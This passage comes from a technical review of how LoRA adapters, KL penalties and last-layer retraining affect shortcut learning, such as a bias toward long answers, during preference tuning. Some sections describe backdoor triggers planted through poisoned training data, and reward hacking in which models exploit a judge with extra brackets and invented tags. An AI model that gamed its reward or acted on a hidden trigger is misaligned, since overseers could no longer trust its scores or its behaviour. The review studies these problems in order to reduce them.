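LoRA's advantage also disappeared at high learning rates. In a test on one task, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it had no significant relation to the number of intruder dimensions.

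The advantage also reversed when the team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter into the model after each task and starting a new one. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the model lost its earlier skills faster than under full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. A developer who does preference tuning in rounds, with a new adapter each time, may run the same risk. The sum of these low-rank adapters could have a much higher rank than any one of them.

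### Simple features and familiar features

Learning less would be a good guard against shortcuts if adapters mainly left out surface cues. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that full fine-tuning has a strong simplicity bias, meaning it favours simple features whatever the task. It reports that LoRA instead has a similarity bias, favouring features that were already common in the pretraining data. The published abstract gives no models, datasets or effect sizes, so this is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established result.

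The similarity bias is plausible because a low-rank correction has only a few directions to work with, so it may gain more by strengthening features the model already computes than by building new ones. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that adapters may amplify features that a model learned in pretraining but didn't emphasize. It also shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that stronger pretraining can slow later adaptation through LoRA. Consistent with this, some later pretraining checkpoints in its experiments ended up worse on the new task despite being better on the original one.

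Applied to preference tuning, the two biases sort possible rules roughly like this:

| | Common in pretraining | Rare in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Writing longer answers, using lists or bold text | Responding to an arbitrary string of symbols |
| Complicated | Judging whether a familiar kind of claim is correct, following social stereotypes | Memorizing individual annotators' mistakes |

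Full fine-tuning should favour the rules in the top row, and LoRA those in the left-hand column. LoRA should therefore be less likely to learn the arbitrary string, and should learn relatively more of the complicated but familiar rules. The most hopeful prediction for adapters is that this should include correctness about familiar subjects.

Length and formatting are in the top left, where both biases favor learning them. Pretraining data includes long and short documents on every subject, and many web pages with lists and bold text. If the hypothesis is right, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA replaces one reason to learn these cues with another. An adapter might still rely on them less if it learned the intended feature much better, but it wouldn't be particularly resistant to the cues themselves.

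Hedging is harder to classify. Avoiding hedges in every answer belongs in the same category as length and formatting. Hedging only when an answer is likely to be wrong is complicated, and it may or may not use features learned in pretraining.

The prediction also depends on whether "familiar" means common in pretraining or common in the reference model's answers. Long text may be common in pretraining even though the reference model usually gives short answers. An adapter that stays close to the model's usual answers would lengthen them less, as happened in the two comparisons from preference tuning, but one that favours features familiar from pretraining could lengthen them just as much.

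### Faults that the base model already has

Because low-rank adapters favour what the model already knows, they can also preserve its faults. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, tried to remove toxic and stereotyped completions from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. They collected toxic completions of prompts about gender and sexuality, had another model write five harmless alternatives to each, and trained on the alternatives. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic behaviour, while adapters with low ranks kept most of it. The tuned models' output distributions moved further from the original as the rank increased.

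A restriction that limits how much preference tuning adds to a habit would also limit how much of the habit it can remove. This matters when the reference model already has a habit that the labels are supposed to discourage. For example, supervised training on long model-written answers could make a model wordy before preference tuning begins.

Das and colleagues also tested sentiment classification after reducing the number of examples in one group. The groups were positive and negative texts, not groups of people. At one level of imbalance, GPT-2's accuracy on short sentences differed between the groups by 11.5 percentage points at rank 2, 7.5 at rank 64 and 2.1 with full fine-tuning. For OPT 1.3B, the stronger model, the gaps were 3.8, 3.4 and 3.4 points, so rank made almost no difference to the gap.

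This is weak evidence that a low rank causes the harm. Most settings had only one run, and the toxicity experiments used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, with no reported search for a better rate for the adapters. Adapters often need a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the low-rank models may have been undertrained. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) trained newer reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while preserving their reasoning. An adapter can therefore change at least some unwanted behaviour.

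Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, ran a broader comparison, using two language models and two image models on tasks including hate-speech detection, face classification and translation. They raised LoRA's rank where necessary so that it could match full fine-tuning's performance on each task. LoRA didn't consistently make accuracy or errors less equal between groups than full fine-tuning did. It did in some cases with a smaller image model, but the difference disappeared with a stronger one.

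The translation experiment comes closest to testing shortcut learning. Turkish has a gender-neutral pronoun, so a translator into English has to choose between "he" and "she". When the training translations followed gender stereotypes, models trained with either method learned much of the bias. At similar translation quality, Llama 2 7B was less biased with LoRA, while Mistral 7B was about equally biased with both methods.

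Ding and colleagues also varied the rank of Mistral's adapter from 1 to 4,096. Once the rank was high enough for good translations, further increases barely changed the bias. No rank they tested gave good translations without the stereotype. This would be expected if learning the stereotype takes no more capacity than learning the task, as is probably true of the length shortcut.

### Wrong labels and planted triggers

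Randomly flipped labels hurt low-rank adapters more than full fine-tuning in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), even though an adapter that can't memorize individual mistakes might seem safer with careless labels. They trained BERT-large, a 2018 model, on six two-way classification tasks and repeated each run five times. As they flipped more labels, accuracy fell further with rank-8 adapters than with full fine-tuning, particularly on two of the tasks. Across ranks from 4 to 512, low ranks did much worse than high ones on the corrupted data, though all ranks did well on clean data.

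Planted triggers produced the reverse result. The team added an odd string of punctuation to some training examples and gave those examples the same label, so that a model could learn to predict the label from the string alone. LoRA was up to 30% more resistant to this than full fine-tuning on some tasks, and lower ranks were more resistant than higher ones.

Liang and colleagues explain both results by the number of directions in which training can change the model. To learn a trigger, a model must change its response to triggered examples but not to ordinary ones. This is easier when the two kinds of example push the weights in separate directions, and a low-rank adapter has few directions available. For the same reason, it can't easily isolate the effect of a wrong label, so the error interferes with the general rule. This is compatible with the evidence in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*,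 because a label that an adapter can't memorize may either have little effect or distort what the adapter learns from the other examples.

Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low ranks and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for high ranks and full fine-tuning. Some of the apparent effect of rank could therefore come from the tenfold difference in learning rate.

The result on flipped labels, even if right, is weak evidence about surface cues. In the simplified DPO model of Moya and colleagues, the learned weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the average difference between winners and losers and Σ measures how the differences vary. If a fraction ρ of the labels flip at random, the average becomes (1 − ρ)μ − ρμ = (1 − 2ρ)μ, because each flip reverses the sign of a difference. Σ stays the same because it depends on products in which the signs cancel. Flipping 20% of the labels therefore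 shrinks every weight to 60% of its former value without changing the ratio between the weights on length and the intended feature.

The trigger result is more relevant to shortcuts, but a trigger is an unusual shortcut. It is simple, rare in pretraining and perfectly matched to a label, so the similarity bias should make LoRA resist learning it. Length, unlike a trigger, is common in pretraining. LoRA's resistance is also only relative. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant triggers in LoRA adapters too.

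### Examples on which annotators disagree

Preference labels also contain real disagreement, which may affect adapters differently from random mistakes. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) studied this using a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Steele trained six models on the majority answers and tracked the loss on each training example. Steele counted an example as contested if its votes were roughly as divided as an even two-way split, or more so.

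Under LoRA, the average loss on contested examples rose during training in all six models, while the loss on examples with strong agreement generally fell. With full fine-tuning, which Steele ran only on the four smaller models, the loss fell on both kinds. Unreliable majority labels don't seem to explain the difference. For RoBERTa with a rank-4 adapter, the loss rose by 0.170 when Steele trained on the majority answer and by 0.176 on the full distribution of votes.

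If this also happens in preference tuning, an adapter would learn mainly from the pairs on which annotators agree. That could help if they agree because one answer is clearly better, but it could do harm if they agree most readily when one answer is obviously longer or neater, and disagree when the choice depends on a subtle error. The adapter would then learn the easy preference and do worse on the pairs that could correct it. This is speculation, since Steele's task had no preference pairs and no length cue.

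Two results count against a simple version of Steele's explanation that low rank causes the rising loss. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the loss on contested examples rose by 0.098 at rank 4 and by 0.131 at rank 16, so raising the rank didn't help. IA³, another method that trains very few weights, didn't show the pattern in the one model Steele tried it on.

The models also differed in how well they learned the task. Steele used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for every method, and RoBERTa's average accuracy on new examples was about 56% at rank 4, 62% at rank 16 and 68% with full fine-tuning. Under full fine-tuning, the loss fell on examples that the model trained on repeatedly, so some of the drop may come from memorizing disputed answers rather than from better judgment. A matched comparison, with a higher learning rate for the adapter, would show how much of the effect remains.

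### How the learning rate can create a gap

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the learning rate alone can change such comparisons. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, they trained two 400-million-weight models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads a whole text at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right as chatbots do. They used the same data and rank-16 adapters throughout, with 15 runs for most settings.

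They first used the usual tenfold ratio of learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. On the encoder, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, a lead of 2.06 percentage points. They then tried six learning rates for each method and chose the best on separate data. With those rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, so full fine-tuning no longer led, although the adapter, rank and training data were unchanged.

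The best learning rate for each method was a quarter of the original, so the tenfold ratio was right but both rates were too high. This hurt LoRA more: in the search, it lost 3.4 points at the original rate relative to its best rate, while full fine-tuning lost 0.2. At five times the original rates, LoRA's accuracy fell to 68.0%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. The right ratio is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. LoRA's results also varied much more from run to run at the original rate, so a single unlucky run could have made it look far worse than it was.

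Alderete and colleagues also tested something close to a shortcut. Alarming words often appear in unsafe prompts, but they also appear in harmless ones, so a classifier that relies on them will flag both. The table shows how often models flagged harmless prompts that looked harmful, and how often they flagged toxic prompts. All figures come from runs at the original learning rates. In the last pair, the decoder also learned to write a one-sentence reason after its label.

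| Model and training | Method | Accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt | Harmless prompts flagged | Toxic prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label only | LoRA | 82.6% | 37.9% | 89.0% |
| Encoder, label only | Full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Decoder, label only | LoRA | 78.7% | 66.0% | 81.8% |
| Decoder, label only | Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Decoder, label and reason | LoRA | 82.7% | 29.1% | 88.4% |
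| Decoder, label and reason | Full fine-tuning | 82.6% | 34.2% | 93.0% |

In both label-only pairs, LoRA flagged many more harmless prompts and was less accurate. The extra flags look like greater reliance on alarming words, but they may come from a poor learning rate, which caused the encoder's lower accuracy.

The last pair is a better comparison because the two methods were almost equally accurate. In that pair, LoRA flagged about five percentage points fewer harmless prompts but also about five points fewer toxic ones, so it was no better at telling the two apart. Training the decoder to give a reason had a much larger effect than the choice of method. It cut the share of harmless prompts flagged from 66.0% to 29.1% with LoRA and from 45.7% to 34.2% with full fine-tuning.

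## Penalties for moving away from the reference model

A KL penalty limits changes to a model's answers rather than to its weights. Developers mainly use it to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without writing better answers. It protects inconsistently against learning surface cues, because it depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on why it changed.

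### What the penalty can tell apart

In the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective, an answer's log-odds rise by its reward divided by β. If a reward model gives one answer an extra point for being correct and another an extra point for being long, tuning raises the odds of both by the same factor. How much length counts relative to correctness therefore depends only on the reward model.

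The penalty depends on how rare a habit is in the reference model's answers. If the reference model does something with probability p, making the tuned model do it every time adds −log p nats per answer. The Llama 3 model that Zhang and colleagues started from used lists in 27.0% of answers and bold text in 0.4%. If those rates were the same for every prompt, always using lists would add 1.3 nats and always using bold text would add 5.5. The increases they saw under iterative DPO, to 55.6% and 26.9%, would add only about 0.2 and 0.9 nats.

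Learning the intended feature can require as little KL divergence from the reference model as learning a shortcut. If the reference model is right half the time, a tuned model that could recognize its correct answers could be right every time with a divergence of 0.7 nats. A limit on KL divergence can therefore block a cue that is rare in the reference model's outputs, but a limit tight enough to block a common cue would probably block much of the useful learning too.

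In reinforcement learning, the penalty can also affect length directly. It is summed over tokens, so once a model has drifted, longer answers are penalized more. The small MultiPref model drifted by 0.033 nats per token. At that rate, 100 extra tokens add 3.3 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.33 points when β is 0.1. This pressure toward short answers disappears at the exact optimum, where the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer, but real training stops well before that. The pressure may partly explain why Sun and colleagues got much shorter answers with a KL penalty than without one, at almost the same win rate.

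### Why β leaves the balance unchanged

In the simplified DPO model of Moya and colleagues, every learned weight is proportional to 1/β, so β cancels from the ratio of the surface weight to the intended one:

θ_s/θ_q = (Σ_qq μ_s − Σ_qs μ_q) / (Σ_ss μ_q − Σ_qs μ_s)

The implicit reward multiplies the log ratio by β again, so β doesn't change how the tuned model ranks any pair.

The conclusion about β also holds for large margins, even though that formula assumes small ones. The DPO loss for this model contains β and θ only as the product βθ. If some value u of that product minimizes the loss, then θ = u/β minimizes it for every β. The same holds for any loss that depends only on the margin.

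The argument assumes that training reaches a minimum, which may not exist. If some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further. The margins then keep growing, so the final balance depends on when training stops.

Stopping early has a similar effect even when a minimum exists. In the simplified model, runs with different values of β follow the same path in βθ but at different speeds. Doubling β makes a run four times as fast under plain gradient descent, and about twice as fast under optimizers such as RMSProp, which rescale the gradient. After a fixed number of steps, a run with a low β is therefore at an earlier point on the path, where the average differences between winners and losers matter most. If those averages favour length, a low β leaves the model relying more on length.

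A weight penalty also breaks the cancellation. With the penalty from the earlier squared-norm example, the equilibrium for any β is

(Σ + (4λ/β²)I)θ = (2/β)μ

so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 makes the weight penalty count 100 times as much relative to Σ. In that example, length contributed four times as much as the intended feature when β was 1. When β is 0.1, it contributes about 15 times as much.

In a neural network, the features can change during training, so a weaker penalty may let the model build features that a stronger one doesn't. Moya and colleagues' experiments with neural networks and language models don't establish that changing β leaves the balance unchanged. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the balance shifted away from length on two datasets and toward it on the third.

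### Reward against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how reward changes with KL divergence. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion weights, called the gold model, instead of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

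The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from the reference model. The penalty slowed the drift and made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, the proxy score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

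Newer experiments suggest that the penalty does more than imitate early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes against reward models and chose a stopping point for each run by its win rate during training. The penalty still raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest.

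The 2022 results also show why a KL budget is hard to transfer between methods. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to achieve the same improvement. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour greatly.

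Neither score measures a bias that annotators share. The gold model was trained on human judgments, so if it gives long answers higher scores, a model that learns to write them appears to improve. Gao and colleagues mention that optimized models in their other experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better, but they did not measure length here.

### Win rates under direct preference optimization

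In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in methods with no separate reward model. They tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate good summaries, then made one pass through the pairs. The team used seven values of β and three losses. If z is the difference in implicit reward between winner and loser, the losses are:

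| Method | Loss on each pair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | Always rewards a larger margin |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | Aims for a margin of exactly 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | Stops once the margin reaches 1 |

GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Runs with large budgets often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well. A smaller set of runs with Gemma 2 2B and dialogue data showed a similar pattern.

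IPO kept the models closer to the reference at the same β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The smallest model, which drifted furthest, began to decline almost at once. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size in their 2022 experiments, where models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. This may be because DPO makes the language model serve as its own reward model, so a smaller language model is also a smaller reward model. Smaller reward models did give worse results in those experiments.

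### Does a tight budget favour simple features?

Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that limited capacity favours simple features. They base this on regressions of the log ratio of each tuned model's own answers on answer length, fitted separately for each model and checkpoint. The R² was higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and higher under small KL budgets at every model size.

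If the hypothesis is right, it counts against most limits on trainable capacity. But R² can fall while the effect on length grows. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 20 tokens. Under a tight budget, each extra token adds 0.05 to the log ratio, so length contributes a standard deviation of 1. If everything else also contributes 1, R² is 50%. Under a loose budget, each extra token adds 0.10, so length contributes 2, and everything else contributes 4. R² falls to 20%, even though the model's bias toward longer answers has doubled.

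The variation that length doesn't explain need not reflect quality either. Win rates fell at large budgets, so some of the extra change was useless or harmful. A model that drifts in random directions will have a lower R² for length without learning more about good summaries.

The result for model size has another possible explanation. When a model scores its own answers, the average log ratio per token is its KL divergence per token, which is positive. Longer answers therefore tend to have larger log ratios even if tuning taught the model nothing about length. If the drift is small and tokens vary independently, this alone gives roughly

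R² = kV / (kV + 2T)

where k is the divergence per token, T is the average length and V is the variance of the lengths. For summaries averaging 50 tokens with a standard deviation of 20, R² would be 17% at a drift of 0.05 nats per token and 44% at 0.2. The smallest Pythia model drifted furthest at a given β, so it could have the highest R² for this reason. The result for KL budgets can't come from this effect, which predicts a lower R² under a smaller budget.

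Training time could explain the result for budgets. A checkpoint can have a low KL divergence because β is high or because training has just begun. As the simplified DPO model shows, the first steps can favour length more than the final weights do. If many of the low-divergence points are early checkpoints, the high R² at low divergence may be due more to short training than to a tight limit.

The Pythia models differed in size, but the team trained all of each model's weights. The finding that a small model relies more on length therefore doesn't imply that a large model will too when most of its weights are frozen.

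A better test would start every run from the same model. Some runs would use a high β and train to convergence, while others would use a low β and stop when they reached the same KL divergence. A third group would train adapters of different ranks to that divergence. The developer would compare accuracy gaps for length among checkpoints that are equally accurate on pairs whose responses are similar in length. If limited capacity favours simple features, the high-β runs and the low-rank adapters should have larger gaps than the runs that stopped early. Repeating the test with several base models, each training the same number of weights, would show the added effect of model size.

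The results should include the regression slope and average answer length as well as R², because a limit that raises R² but halves the growth in length could still be useful.

### How the DPO loss adds its own length bias

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which can cause a reliance on length that limiting trainable capacity would not remove. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the effect to the difference between the sums for the preferred and rejected responses.

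Suppose the winner has 200 tokens, the loser has 100, and every token in both has a log ratio of 0.01. The average log ratio is the same for both answers, but the total is 2 for the winner and 1 for the loser. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 in the winner's favor. If the winner had been the shorter answer, the margin would have been −0.1.

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward of long winners, learns more from them and neglects short ones. But a larger margin reduces a pair's weight in the gradient, which counteracts this effect, although a longer answer also contributes more tokens to the gradient. The bias also reverses when the log ratios are negative, which is common for winners as well as losers because DPO often lowers the probability of both. The margin of a long winner is then too small, so training gives its pair more weight.

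SamPO addresses this by randomly sampling as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains. In the example, both sums become 1, so the margin is zero. Training still updates all the model's weights, and β keeps its usual role.

To test for the bias, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-labelled preferences. The preferred response was always the longer one in the first set and the shorter one in the second. They tuned Tulu 2 13B, a 2023 model, on each set and averaged its scores on five tests of maths, knowledge and instruction following. The untuned model averaged 49.7%.

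| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer always wins | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Shorter answer always wins | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| Full dataset | 52.0% | 52.8% |

When the preferred answer was always the shorter one, DPO sharply reduced accuracy on the instruction-following test, to 6.0%, compared with 33.9% under SamPO. But SamPO only kept the average score at its starting level, so under either loss the model learned little from this data that the tests measure.

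The effect on answer length varied more. The table gives average lengths in tokens. The win rates in the first two rows are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Those in the other rows come from GPT-4 comparing the tuned model with the model before preference tuning.

| Model and data | DPO: length | DPO: win rate | SamPO: length | SamPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 372 | 15.0% | 339 | 17.6% |
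| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 422 | 23.2% | 375 | 32.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 250 | 74.5% | 113 | 82.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | 54 | 61.0% | 70 | 65.7% |

Tulu's answers averaged 262 tokens before tuning, so SamPO removed 30% of the growth in length. Most of that growth probably came from the preference labels or from the model's other tendencies. DPO barely lengthened the answers of Llama 3, whose developers had already preference-tuned it. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO produced longer answers than DPO.

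A simpler correction averages the log ratios over each answer, then multiplies by the mean length of the pair. It kept Tulu's answers shorter, at 283 tokens, with a win rate of 14.5%. This removed 81% of the growth in length but lowered the win rate by half a point. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because it scored higher and preserves the variation between tokens, but averaging looks like the better choice in this experiment for someone mainly concerned with length.

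### Setting the budget by the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose choosing the KL budget according to the number of preference comparisons. They treat tuning as a search for the best answer among many whose true rewards vary independently around the same average. In this model, no method can improve the expected reward by more than

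σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

A KL budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K answers from the reference model. If the answers' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best one scores about σ√(2K) above the average. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, where p is the fraction of relevant comparisons. The recommended budget is therefore about log(pM), because a larger one lets the model move further from the reference model without any more information about which answers are better.

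Because of the logarithm, extra data makes surprisingly little difference. For MultiPref's 30,847 judgments, log M is 10.3. Ten times as many judgments would raise it to 12.6 and increase the largest possible gain by only about 11%. If 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, the recommended budget for MultiPref falls from 10.3 nats to 5.7.

Multiplying drift per token by average length gives a rough comparison with real training. The small MultiPref model moved by about 12.7 nats per answer and the large one by about 6.8. The small model would exceed the budget in either case, and the large one only if the relevant fraction is low. But nobody knows the right value of p, and tuning uses KL less efficiently than picking the best of many answers.

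To test the predicted gain, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-weight reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish it from √(log M).

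A second way of choosing answers, which approximates the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, gave similar results. Neither method trains a language model. The advice on where to set the budget follows from the theory and still needs testing in preference tuning.

A budget set this way mainly guards against errors caused by too little data. It doesn't address a bias that most annotators share, because in the theory the labels reflect the true reward apart from random noise. It would also leave ample room for longer answers. By the earlier estimate, the rise in length on MultiPref could use as little as 0.05 nats per answer, about 0.5% of a 10.3-nat budget.

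### Penalizing unusual answers

Two newer methods replace the plain KL penalty with one meant to distinguish reward hacking from useful change. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, s, and computes the reward from that list. Training keeps the information in s that helps predict the preference labels and penalizes the rest.

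The team then measures how unusual each new answer is compared with answers from the model before reinforcement learning:

D = √((s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m))

where m is the average of s over those earlier answers and C is its covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as large if it is large relative to the normal variation in that direction. Reinforcement learning maximizes the reward minus γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change its wording freely as long as the reward model's summary of the answer stays within the usual range.

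Across four language models with seven or eight billion weights, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking usually lay far outside that range. Miao and colleagues also compared the new penalty with a KL penalty, using the same reward model for both. On Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model with the new penalty on 57.0% of helpfulness prompts and the model with the KL penalty on 13.0%, with ties on the rest. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30.0% and 24.2%.

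Much of the new method's advantage on helpfulness seems to come from removing the KL penalty. Against a model trained with no penalty, it won only 28.2% of the helpfulness prompts and lost 24.2%. On harmlessness, it won 39.2% and lost 16.3%, so the new method's own penalty contributed more there. GPT-4 judged every comparison, and its judgments favor certain styles.

The method may not do much about length. The compression step removes information that doesn't help predict the labels, but length does help when annotators favour long answers. Length also varies widely among ordinary answers, and the distance is measured relative to that variation, so a moderate increase in length would add little to the distance. The penalty should work better against extreme padding or a style that the earlier model almost never used.

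### Penalizing sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that reward hacking tends to exploit sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer produces a large change in its score. They replace the KL penalty with one on the squared size of the gradient of the expected reward:

maximize J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

J is the average reward of the model's answers and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At a sharp peak, small changes to the weights produce large gradients, so the penalty steers training toward flatter regions. Computing the penalty's exact effect would take a lot of compute, so the method estimates it by shifting the weights slightly along the gradient, computing the gradient again and using the difference between the two.

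Their theory links flat regions to a more accurate reward model, but it assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which fits text very well. The experimental evidence is stronger. The table shows win rates against reference answers in preference tuning. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results. Each regularized run used the best regularization strength the team found for that method and size.

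| Qwen 2.5 model | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

In two more repeats of the 1.5B experiment, the gradient penalty helped most when the reward model was less accurate. The team did not measure the length or formatting of the answers in these repeats.

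Evidence about formatting comes from reinforcement learning rather than preference tuning. A 0.5B model trained on grade-school maths earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following a required format. With no penalty, it concentrated on the format and reached 52.1% accuracy. A gradient penalty raised accuracy to 56.2%, with slightly worse formatting, while a KL penalty lowered accuracy to 44.2%. The KL penalty apparently kept the model from learning to answer correctly as well as from learning the format, which was easier.

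When a small language model judged the maths answers instead, models trained without a penalty learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented tags. Without a penalty, the 1.5B model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%, but it rose to 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. A KL penalty should help in this case because the reference model rarely produces such brackets and tags.

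Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference model is reset to the current model at regular intervals. In theory, the optimum after i rounds is the same as with a single reference and a penalty of β/i, but no fixed β they tried matched the results of resetting. How training reaches a given distance from the reference can therefore matter as well as the distance itself. On the Reddit summaries, resets raised a Pythia 1B model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, according to a gold reward model. With DPO, resets left the win rate almost unchanged, at 45.5% compared with 45.9% without them.

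The gradient penalty could steer a model toward a flat region where the reward is wrong, as its developers point out. They know of no reward with this fault, but a reward model that favors length by adding a little for every extra sentence could plausibly have it. Its scores would change smoothly between similar answers, so there would be no sharp peak for the penalty to discourage.

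## Freezing the features and retraining the last layer

The strongest form of freezing keeps all of a network's internal features fixed and trains only a new last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those features. Training then can't build a new detector for length or any other cue, but it can still put weight on a detector the network already has.

The best-known evidence that retraining only the last layer helps against shortcuts comes from classification rather than preference tuning. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced deep feature reweighting, which freezes the features and retrains the last layer on balanced data.

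### How deep feature reweighting works

The method works only if a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, where the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. A normally trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When plain grey replaced the backgrounds, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data where background and bird were unrelated. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

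Deep feature reweighting corrects those weights in four steps:

1. Train the whole network normally, on data that contains the cue.
2. Collect a small held-out set in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. For Waterbirds this takes about 500 images.
3. Run the held-out images through the frozen network, record the 2,048 numbers that reach its last layer, and rescale each number to have the same spread.
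4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

The rescaling matters because a weight penalty otherwise favours whichever feature varies most, as in the earlier example with length.

The table shows accuracy before and after reweighting on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The text experiments used BERT, an older language model. In MultiNLI, negation words correlate with contradiction between two sentences, and in CivilComments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with toxicity.

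| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the cue is useful. The gains are smaller on text than on images.

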